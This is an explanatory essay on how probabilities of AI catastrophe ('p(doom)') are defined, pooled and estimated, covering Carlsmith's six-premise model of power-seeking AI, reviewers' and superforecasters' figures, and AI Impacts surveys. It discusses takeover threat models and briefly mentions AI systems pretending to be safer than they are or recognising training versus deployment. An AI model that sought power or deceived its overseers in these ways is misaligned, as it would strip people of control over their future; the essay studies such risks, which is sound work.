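# Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe: methods, reporting and use in policy

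## What a probability of AI catastrophe refers to

A probability of AI catastrophe is a person's estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to wipe out humanity or do it comparable, permanent harm. Estimates from researchers, company executives and professional forecasters range from under 0.01% to over 99%. People in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious damage, call a person's estimate their p(doom), with the "p" for probability. By "doom" they usually mean an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

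A probability of AI catastrophe is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly a person expects the event given what they know. It can't be calculated from past frequencies, as an insurer might calculate the risk of a house fire, because no catastrophe of this kind has ever occurred. People usually explain what the number means by comparing it to a lottery. Someone who gives 10% expects a catastrophe exactly as strongly as they would expect to draw the one red ball from an urn of ten. Two people who know the same facts can give different probabilities without either having made a mistake in arithmetic.

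Subjective probabilities must still be consistent with one another. Human extinction would also be an existential catastrophe, so nobody can coherently give 20% to extinction and 10% to existential catastrophe. A person's probabilities should also be calibrated, which means that about one in ten of the events they give 10% should happen. Rain and elections happen often enough to check this, but an AI catastrophe doesn't, so a good record on other questions is at best indirect support for a forecaster's probability of an AI catastrophe.

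The argument for using numbers anyway is that words are even vaguer. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* gives the example of two people who both call themselves optimistic, though one means a risk below 1% and the other a risk below 20%. It also acknowledges that a person's figure may change depending on what they are thinking about, even when they have learned nothing new.

### How the term spread

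The earliest known use of "p(doom)" seems to be a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and, increasingly, AI. Tyler, a skeptic, was writing about predictions of the end of the world in general, and he wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). He suggested, among other reasons, that frightening numbers attract attention.

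For more than a decade, mostly LessWrong users and AI researchers used the term. It became widely used in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the dangers of AI. By that December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) described it as "sweeping the tech world". The numbers reached a still larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a widely read post. Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic as millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction.

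The meaning of "doom" may have shifted as new people began using the word. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* suggests that the people who first worked on existential risk had unusually low discount rates, meaning that they cared about the far future almost as much as the present, and so never needed to define the word for one another. On this account, newcomers who cared more about the near term then used it to mean something else. This is a guess, but it would explain why people disagree about whether "doom" includes a future in which everyone alive today does well but humanity's long-term prospects are gone.

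### Outcome, period, condition and countermeasures

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argues that people should drop the term, largely because it has so many meanings. His list includes the probability that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and that everyone dies shortly after somebody builds superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across the board). These probabilities could differ enormously. They also have different cruxes (questions whose answers would substantially change a person's estimate). The probability of a catastrophe within ten years depends heavily on whether the present type of AI model can reach human-level ability at all, whereas the probability of one after superintelligence is built depends instead on how hard it is to give such a system safe goals.

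A probability of AI catastrophe is usable only if it is reported with the outcome and period it covers, the condition it depends on, and whether it allows for the countermeasures that people will probably take.

Disagreement about which outcomes count as a catastrophe mostly concerns disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. Standard definitions of existential catastrophe include it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), for instance, defines existential risks as threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential, and lists permanent disempowerment alongside extinction. Many people, however, take "doom" to mean only death. A commenter on King's post illustrates the resulting confusion with two imaginary speakers who expect much the same future. Alice says 90% because she thinks disempowerment is very likely. Bob thinks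 disempowerment is 95% likely, but he says 5% because he does not expect AI to kill everyone and he accepts losing control in exchange for progress. Alice concludes that Bob considers disempowerment improbable, so they argue about its likelihood and overlook their actual disagreement, which is about whether it would be acceptable.

Forecasting panels often ask instead about a global catastrophe, an event that kills at least 10% of the people alive. This threshold is easier to judge than "permanent loss of control", but definitions that share it can still describe different events. Grey and Segerie also set a threshold near 10% of the world's population for what they call catastrophic risks, from which humanity can recover, but they count people affected rather than killed. Their examples include mass unemployment that destabilizes whole economies. The probability of such an event could be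 many times higher than the probability that 10% of humanity dies.

The period matters because risk accumulates. Suppose the chance of catastrophe were a constant 1% a year. The total would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, over ten years and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over a century. Two people who both believed this could report 10% and 63% without disagreeing, because they had different periods in mind. According to King, the podcast host Lex Fridman uses the term with no time limit, to mean the probability that AI ever kills us.

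A conditional probability is the probability of an outcome if some stated event happens. Much of the confusion over p(doom) comes from people not stating the condition. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if someone does. If weaker AI could not cause the catastrophe, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. That person could truthfully report either 40%, which is the risk if superintelligence is built, or 20%, which is the overall risk of an AI catastrophe this century.

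An estimate can also be conditional on how developers build the system. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends separating the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from the overall risk, because the difficulty of the problem and the competence of humanity are different questions. As one commenter points out, developers will build superintelligence with the techniques that exist by then, which will not be today's, so the conditional figure may greatly exceed the real danger. Readers will then mistake it for an unconditional forecast.

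Finally, an estimate may or may not account for what people will do to prevent a catastrophe. In the thread reproduced in the same post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic voices in the field, argues that a useful probability would be conditional on action. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Commenters replied that this question is also incomplete, because every policy leaves some chance of extinction and Yudkowsky does not say what chance he would accept. One thought it perfectly reasonable to ask for a probability of AI takeover. Still, Yudkowsky identifies a real problem, because a low estimate may reflect confidence that AI is safe by default or confidence that governments and companies will work hard to make it safe, and these support opposite conclusions about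 whether that work is necessary.

### One researcher, three numbers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later became head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, ran into most of these problems himself. In April 2023 he quoted a few numbers on a podcast, saw people misread them, and wrote a post called "My views on 'doom'" to clear things up. His probabilities, which the LessWrong post *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces in full, were these:

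| Event | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15%: humans build AI systems that take over. 7%: those systems do not take over, but they build smarter AI and a takeover follows later |
| Most humans die within 10 years of building powerful AI | 20% | 11%: because of a takeover. 9%: for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of building powerful AI | 46% | 22%: takeover. 9%: the deaths without takeover. 15%: other ways, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

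"Powerful AI" means AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. Using this list alone, a reporter could truthfully write that Christiano sees a one-in-five chance that most people die, a one-in-five chance that AI takes over, or a nearly even chance that humanity ruins its future.

His estimates for an AI takeover and for the death of most humans are both near 20%, but they overlap only in the 11% in which a takeover kills most people. In the other half of his takeover cases, most people survive, at least at first. His 46% estimate for a ruined future includes the 20% in which most humans die. In the remaining 26 points, which are more than half of the total, most people live on.

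Reports that summarize the middle row as "extinction" are also imprecise. Christiano told a reader that by "most humans" he meant more than half, and he admitted that he had been loose in carrying the 9% into the last row as extinction. The 20% is therefore an upper limit on his probability of extinction within those ten years, and he gave no separate figure for extinction. The list also has no calendar dates, and the ten years begin whenever someone builds the powerful AI.

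Christiano's estimates allow for countermeasures and would be much higher without them. When a reader asked what would happen if nobody made an effort to avoid takeover, he said that his 15% probability of human-built systems taking over would rise to something like 50%, and to perhaps 80–90% if the lack of effort went on indefinitely. He added that "no effort" was hardly coherent as an assumption, since a company that wants a working product will put some effort into controlling it.

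Christiano asked readers to treat his figures as having half a significant digit, and said that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after without having learned anything. Only the 15% figure had much to do with his work, and he did not recommend that others defer to it, let alone to the other figures.

### A person's own view and the view after deference

Christiano's advice about deferring touches on another ambiguity, which remains even after a person has specified the outcome, the period, the condition and the countermeasures. The person may be reporting what they conclude from the arguments, or they may have already adjusted that conclusion toward what other people think.

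*Independent impressions* (Aird, 2021) defines an independent impression as what a person would believe about something if they were not adjusting for other people's beliefs and how trustworthy those people seem. A colleague's good argument that AI systems will be easy to correct can inform this impression, but the fact that the colleague is unworried cannot. An all-things-considered estimate is the probability a person holds after also giving weight to what others believe. Hinton, for example, said in 2024 that he personally thinks the risk is "more than 50 percent" (quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*), but his all-things-considered figure is 10–20%.

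The distinction predates the popularity of p(doom). *Independent impression*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, traces it to the blog Overcoming Bias, where a reader, Rolf Nelson, complained that there was no accepted term for each person's opinion "before they factored in the opinions of the others". Writers returned to the idea around 2017. The entry records that one of them, Gregory Lewis, used the terms "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered", which are perhaps the clearest names for the pair.

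"All things considered" also has a looser use. Christiano applied the phrase to his estimates to mean that they allowed for people's efforts to prevent a disaster, which is separate from deference. An estimate can account for either without the other, so readers can't tell from the phrase alone which one it includes.

### Combining opinions

A researcher who adjusts her estimate toward her peers' has to decide how far to move and how to calculate the result. Suppose her independent impression is 50%, her peers' estimate is 10%, and she gives their judgment the same weight as her own. The obvious method is to average the probabilities, which gives (50% + 10%) / 2 = 30%.

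Many forecasters prefer to average log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p / (1 − p). A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, and 10% to odds of 1 to 9. Log odds are the natural logarithms of these ratios, here 0 and about −2.20. Their average is about −1.10, which corresponds to odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%.

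Evidence multiplies odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so equal steps on the log-odds scale represent equal amounts of evidence. Moving from 90% to 99% takes as much evidence as moving from 10% to 1%, and both take more than moving from 50% to 80%, although the last is a much larger change in percentage points. A commenter on King's post used the same scale to answer the complaint that an estimate good only to within a factor of ten is worthless. If the odds could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, an estimate of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) covers a range from about 1% (1 to 90) to about 53% (10 to 9), which is wide but narrower than 0 to 100%.

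Averaging log odds also gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after they average. Suppose that the researcher and her peers all learn of a test result that is three times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Her odds rise from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, or 75%, and theirs rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3, or 25%. The log-odds average is then 50%. If they average first, they get 25%, and the evidence raises that to 50%. With plain averaging, they get 50% if they update first and about 56% if they average first, and it is hard to see why the order should matter.

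Plain averaging has the advantage that the parts still add up to the whole. Suppose the researcher's 50% consists of 30% for extinction and 20% for disempowerment, and her peers' 10% consists of 5% for each. The plain averages are 17.5% and 12.5%, which sum to the plain average of 30% for the total. The log-odds averages are about 13% and 10%, which sum to 23%, although the log-odds average for the total was 25%. Averaging log odds also gives great influence to anyone who is nearly certain. If the peers had said 0.1% instead of 10%, the plain average would be 25% and the log-odds average only 3%. A single answer of exactly zero would pull the log-odds result to zero whatever anyone else thought, which is a serious objection on a topic where some people do answer "zero". Neither method is correct in general, so a pooled figure is hard to interpret unless its author says which method was used.

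Both methods go wrong when the inputs already reflect deference to others. If the researcher publishes 30% without saying that it is an average, and one of her peers, still at 10%, takes it for her independent view and averages again, he arrives at 20%. Had he known that her own view was 50%, he would have reached 30%. His opinion is counted twice, once in her number and once directly, so it carries three quarters of the weight. An outsider who hears 30% and 20% will also think the two nearly agree, although their own readings of the evidence are 40 percentage points apart.

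In a larger group, deference can make one prominent person's view look like a consensus. Suppose a famous scientist's estimate is 50% and ten colleagues' own impressions are all 10%. The average of the eleven is about 14%. If each colleague instead gives half weight to the scientist's estimate before reporting, all ten report 30% and the average rises to about 32%, even though the evidence is the same.

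As a remedy, *EA Concepts: Share Impressions Before Credences* recommends that people first exchange their independent impressions and then each defer once. Aird also tries to keep independent impressions separate from beliefs formed after deferring to others. In public debate on AI, almost nobody says which of the two their number represents, and for most published figures it is impossible to tell how much one expert's view already reflects another's.

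Anyone reporting a large group's answers must also choose between the mean and the median. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, so a minority answering 80% or 90% can raise it a lot even if most people answer close to zero. The median is the middle answer when all are put in order, and it doesn't change if the highest answers become more extreme. When the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2023 about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction?* (2024) said experts had offered "an average estimate of 5%", but most people would take "average" to refer to the mean, which was nearly three times as high.

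## Estimates built from a chain of premises

A researcher can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by listing the events that would all have to happen for it to occur, giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying those probabilities. For two events, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A), and the rule extends to any number of events. The rule is exact, so a wrong answer must come from the probabilities used or from leaving out catastrophes that could happen without all the listed events.

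*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known estimate of this kind. Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that by 2070 AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. He left out other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as people deliberately using obedient systems to do harm.

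### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which he calls APS systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research or political strategy. They make and carry out plans, and their models of the world are accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having more power.

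He gave 65% to the first premise, that it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070. He based this on his own forecast of AI progress, which he did not defend in the report, and invited readers to substitute theirs.

If such systems are feasible, he thought it 80% likely that there would be strong incentives to build them, because planning and strategic awareness would help with many of the tasks people want done. Most of the other 20% came from the possibility that collections of specialized systems could do those tasks without amounting to an APS system.

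The third premise concerns alignment, the problem of giving AI systems objectives that do not lead them to act against human wishes. It holds that APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that would seek it but still look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith gave this premise a probability of 40%. With present methods, developers select systems that score well on measured behavior, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. A system might also pretend to be safer than it is. But he thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, that ordinary tests would expose many problems, and that fifty years was a long time to make progress.

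Given the earlier premises, he estimated a 65% chance that some deployed systems would seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. He expected the less responsible developers to deploy risky systems and the others to feel pressure to follow. His main reason for doubt was that smaller failures, or "warning shots", would come first and people might respond to them.

He gave 40% to the next step, in which the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. This is a large step, since a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but a world that had failed to prevent that much damage would already be in serious trouble. Finally, he gave 95% to the premise that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, though he admitted that he hadn't thought about it very much.

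The product is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit every premise. In a May 2022 note, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without giving new figures for the premises.

### How much the product moves

Small changes to the probability of every premise can change the final estimate a lot. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, and six at 90% give 53%, so ten more points per premise double the result. If Carlsmith had been ten points less confident in each of his premises, his estimate would have been 1.6%. Ten points more, with the last premise capped at 100%, would have given almost 13%. Few people could say whether 40% or 50% better describes their view of how hard alignment will be.

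Carlsmith ran a similar check, in which low-end and high-end inputs gave totals of about 1% and 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which comes to just under 5%. This is close to his original figure but supports it only weakly, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions.

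The first premise is the easiest to update. A reader who is now certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the overall estimate to about 8% if the later probabilities stay the same. Those probabilities may also change, since an earlier arrival leaves less time to solve alignment.

### What the reviewers gave

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects those that the reviewers agreed to publish. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reached a total of 77% with the three-premise version, while Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, reached 0.4%. A commenter on the page gives the philosopher David Thorstad's total as 0.00002%, almost four million times lower than Soares's.

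In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares also gave quick probability estimates for all six premises, so his figures can be compared directly with Carlsmith's. The running product in each row is the probability that every premise up to and including that row is true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Soares | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 85% | 85% |
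| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 100% | 85% |
| Alignment is much harder than building attractive but unsafe systems | 40% | 21% | 90% | 77% |
| Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 95% | 73% |
| It disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 95% | 69% |
| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% | 69% |

Soares gives every premise a higher probability than Carlsmith does, but his figure is more than double Carlsmith's for only two of them, the difficulty of alignment and the step from a trillion dollars of damage to disempowerment. Using Soares's figures for those two premises in Carlsmith's chain raises the total from 5% to 27%.

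Soares and Carlsmith disagree about disempowerment partly because they disagree about warning shots. Soares thinks few systems will be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, so he doubts there will be many warnings of that size. He also expects people to waste any that come. He points out that COVID-19 was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and he did not expect governments to stop even the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he pointed to the much stronger reaction to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought that if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, the backlash might include research bans and even threats of war. He was, however, considering a higher figure for the disempowerment premise, because worlds with a trillion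 dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might overlap more than he had assumed. Doubling the figure to 80% would by itself bring his total to about 10%.

In 2023 the company Good Judgment put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a measured record of high accuracy on short-range questions. They gave the last three premises far lower probabilities than Carlsmith did, with medians of 25% for the trillion dollars of damage, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for disempowerment being an existential catastrophe. Their median for all six premises together was 1%.

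These medians do not multiply to 1%. The last three alone multiply to 0.5%, and the first three can only lower that. The figures are still consistent, because the median of a group's overall estimates need not equal the product of its median answers to the parts. Multiplying those median answers is therefore not a reliable way to recover a panel's overall estimate.

The 40% on the last premise also differs from the other figures because it depends largely on what people value. A forecaster who replaced that 40% with Carlsmith's 95% and changed nothing else would more than double her total. The panel's estimate therefore differs from Carlsmith's partly because they disagree about which outcomes would be catastrophic.

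The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly human ability in all areas) arrives by 2070. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by then. The 6% is consistent with their 1% estimate because it is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070 and covers 130 more years.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

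Garfinkel was surprised at how small the product of his own probabilities was. He would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent, and he accepted that the many steps might have lowered his estimate. Another reviewer, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, said his real view was more pessimistic than the product of his six answers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. According to Soares, people who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near 50%, so with n steps the product drifts toward 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. That is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the multi-stage format.

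The error usually comes from forgetting that each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. Suppose people are equally likely to handle AI badly, in which case each of six steps has a 95% chance of happening, or well, in which case each has a 35% chance. Before any step has happened, each has a 65% chance, and multiplying six of these gives 7.5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.95⁶ and 0.35⁶, which is about 37%, almost five times as high. Each step that happens is evidence that people are handling AI badly, so after five steps the probability of the sixth has risen from 65% to about 95%.

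Carlsmith had listed this danger in the report. He also acknowledged that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so extra premises generally lower the result. But he noted that reducing an argument to one or two premises can hide how much it requires. In his replies to Soares, he gave the example of a prediction that a person will win the lottery and shortly afterward be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. That prediction does require several unlikely things, so anyone estimating its probability should multiply.

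Carlsmith's remedy is to find the common cause that links the steps and make it a separate premise. Soares had cited the statistician Nate Silver's multi-stage forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination as an example of the fallacy. For that case, Carlsmith suggested asking directly whether Trump was a very effective campaigner. For AI, he thought the common cause might be very fast progress or general incompetence in how societies respond. Other factors seemed unrelated to him, such as the technical difficulty of alignment and how well governments behave, so he saw no reason to expect the probabilities of all the steps to rise together.

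A commenter on the reviews page argued that people should be less hesitant to assign very high probabilities than very low ones, because giving a premise 100% has the same effect as leaving it out. A critic could always think of ten more premises, and even at 99% each they would lower the final estimate by about a tenth.

Carlsmith had also restated his argument in terms of survival, listing six ways for things to go right, any one of which would be enough. This gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares did not consider the restatement a check at all, because answers near 50% on each item push the chance of survival toward 63 in 64. He wanted a list of conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive, for example at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. If their probabilities are 50%, 75% and 60%, which he said were not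 his own numbers, the chance of survival is only 22.5%.

Carlsmith replied that this result depends on survival requiring all three. If humanity had even a 30% chance of surviving with at least one missing, and was certain to survive with all three, its overall chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%. Listing requirements for survival can therefore exaggerate the danger as easily as listing requirements for catastrophe can understate it.

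### Several routes to catastrophe

If catastrophe can happen in several independent ways, its probability is 1 minus the probability that none of them happens. Three routes at 10% each give 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares uses this structure to explain why he puts the probability of ruin above 90%. He argues that most outcomes are ruinous and that survival requires many things to go right. In his account, a leading organization needs a way to use AGI that prevents others from destroying the world, and enough time to make its system safe. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, managers have to recognize fake solutions under pressure, and nobody can leak the technology.

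Soares concedes that these requirements are linked, since a society competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. His estimate of the chance of survival therefore cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many requirements he lists. Links between the steps in a chain make their product larger, whereas links between routes make the total smaller. If the three 10% routes always occurred together, for example, the total would be 10% rather than 27%.

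In the comments, a reader called titotal objected that Soares had not even stated one of his premises, that an AI system which goes wrong early will succeed in defeating humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended it by arguing that human intelligence is easy to surpass. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that went beyond 2,500 years of human thinking about the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a related argument: AGI could have many advantages over people, including speed and mathematical ability, and any one of these might let it quickly outperform people. A single premise in a chain can thus come true in several ways. But outperforming people at science is different from overpowering them, and titotal's objection was to the claim that AI would overpower them.

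Carlsmith did not think that his premises left out anything close to half of the probability of a power-seeking catastrophe. If he is right, the full probability is less than twice the figure he got by multiplying the premises' probabilities together.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also divides the risk by route, and it analyzes the step from a catastrophe to an existential outcome separately. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), which also divides the risk by route, points out that a measure against one danger can worsen another. For example, restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies might prevent misuse but could also concentrate power. A policy that halves the probability of one route may therefore reduce the total by less than the formula implies, or increase it.

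### Four protections that must all fail

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) focuses on survival rather than catastrophe. It starts with an argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity, then identifies four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happens, the systems' goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals wouldn't prevent this.

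The probability of destruction is the probability that all four protections fail. The paper ends with rough estimates of P(doom) based on several sets of subjective probabilities, which gives a range of answers for readers with different starting views. The result is as sensitive to its inputs as Carlsmith's. If each protection had an independent 50% chance of failing, the probability of destruction would be about 6%. At 80% it would be 41%, and at 90% it would be 66%.

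A commentary in the same journal, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), praises the paper for reversing the usual reasoning, so that a decision-maker starts by assuming destruction and then looks for ways out. The reversal changes what people must justify, but the estimate is still a chain, since every protection must fail for humanity to be destroyed. People who give each failure a middling probability will again get a low total. The protections may also fail for the same reason. For example, companies racing one another could block a ban and also cut corners on alignment and monitoring. If all four protections held or failed together, a 50% chance of failure for each would mean a 50% chance of destruction instead of 6%.

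The estimates also cover different periods. In their responses to critics, Cappelen and colleagues explain that they are considering alignment failures over thousands of years, while Carlsmith's estimates end in 2070. Because risk accumulates over time, the two sets of estimates are not comparable.

### Uncertainty about each step

Carlsmith gave each premise a single probability and multiplied them, although he was unsure of all the figures. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, examines what happens when the calculation includes that uncertainty. It uses a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why humanity sees no sign of alien civilizations.

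In one survey, 42 people interested in AI risk estimated the probabilities of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The questions assumed that somebody invents AGI, set no deadline, and excluded cases in which people order a system to cause the catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. Respondents' direct estimates of the same outcome averaged 23.2%, so the chain again gave a somewhat lower figure.

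Next, the author had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean, which comes from averaging logarithms, was 1.6%. The author gives this figure as the headline estimate but puts more weight on the finding that we probably live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

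Low products are common because a single low answer is enough to make the product low. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth step couldn't raise that figure, even at 100%.

Uncertainty about the probability of each step can make the mean of the product much higher than the median. Suppose there are two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 99%, independently of the other. In a quarter of cases both are 1%, and the product is 0.01%. In half of cases one is 1% and the other is 99%, and the product is about 1%. In the last quarter both are 99%, and the product is about 98%. The median product is about 1%, but the mean is 25%.

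A decision based on expected value, which weighs each outcome by its probability, needs the mean. If nearly all the balls in one of four urns are red and the other three urns contain almost no red balls, the chance of drawing red from an urn picked at random is about 25%. At a mean probability of 25%, a government that could prevent the catastrophe for certain at a cost equal to 5% of the damage should pay, because it would avoid an expected loss of 25% of the damage. If it used the median of 1%, it would refuse.

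The essay's simulation doesn't change the mean. When a computer draws each step's value independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages (18.7%), apart from sampling error. The author acknowledges that the simple mean stays near the usual estimates and that people could argue over whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds, but it doesn't for an expected-value decision.

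The spread does matter if someone can find out whether the risk is high or low before paying. In the two-step case, a free and perfect test would let the government pay only in the dangerous quarter of cases. Its expected cost, including expected damage from the small risk in the other cases, would fall from 5% of the damage to less than 2%. This supports the essay's recommendation to spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low.

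The method's weakest part is its assumption that the steps are independent. If the two steps in the example were always either both 1% or both 99%, the mean would be about 49%, nearly twice the figure for independent steps. The simulation may lose real correlations of this kind because it can combine a pessimist's answer on alignment with an optimist's on disempowerment. The author describes the method as "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and leaves a correction to a better statistician. The simulated worlds also mix different people's opinions, whose spread may be wider or narrower than any one informed person's uncertainty.

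### Finding where people differ

The survey shows that premise-based models are good at locating disagreement. Fourteen of the 42 respondents called themselves at least marginally expert, and the product of their average answers was 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for all respondents. The two groups gave similar answers to most questions, but differed widely on whether a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity. The experts put this at 76% and the whole group at 57%. The essay attributes almost all of the gap in the totals to this question, which is a little too strong, because substituting the experts' answer on that step alone raises the whole group's total only to about 25%. The question still separates the two groups more than any other, and it also separates Carlsmith from the superforecasters.

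Dividing an argument into premises can also show which parts people can investigate now. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with slightly different claims of its own. One is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or deployment, which researchers can test on existing models. Researchers have no comparable way to test whether a failure that causes a trillion dollars of damage would grow into the loss of all human control.

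The inputs can be wrong even if the multiplication is correct, and some critics argue that no theory supports them. Carlsmith thought his premises too imprecise for a prediction market, and he also doubted his own judgment. He discussed AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about it. His scenario also felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such detailed pictures of the future are usually wrong.

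## Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

A survey can ask hundreds or thousands of people the same question, including many who have never written about the subject, so it can reach far beyond the colleagues who share Carlsmith's concern. Respondents usually estimate the probability directly, without estimating each premise separately. The results show how far opinions differ within a group, but they depend heavily on who answers and on the exact question.

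### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers who had published at leading academic venues. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those asked in 2016 and 2022, so the answers can show how opinion changes.

In 2022 the survey had 738 participants. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that AI Impacts increased the number of venues from two to six the next year, and that 2,778 researchers took part. The main question on extreme outcomes asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question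 for a different audience. The question had no deadline. It also combined extinction with disempowerment, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 5% was for extinction.

AI Impacts collected its newest answers, from 1,580 respondents, in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial publication Portfolio, the mean answer to the same general question was 18.3% and the median was 10%. AI Impacts also asked two other versions of the question. Across the three versions, 1,489 people answered, of whom 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

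Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles for extinction or extreme disempowerment as 1%, 10% and 25%. The upper two fit Portfolio's figures, in which about half of the respondents gave 10% or more and about a quarter gave 25% or more. The answers in 2023 ran from 0% to 100%, as noted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the same question to AI models. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. But a lower quartile of 1% means that about three quarters of the researchers gave at least a 1% chance to such a severe outcome, which is substantial agreement.

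The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points, so opinion probably moved much less than the median suggests. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for a long time and then jump to 10%. If 45 out of 100 people answer 10% or more, 20 answer 5% and the rest answer less, the median is 5%. If six of those 20 then change their answer to 10%, the median doubles, but the mean rises by only 0.3 percentage points.

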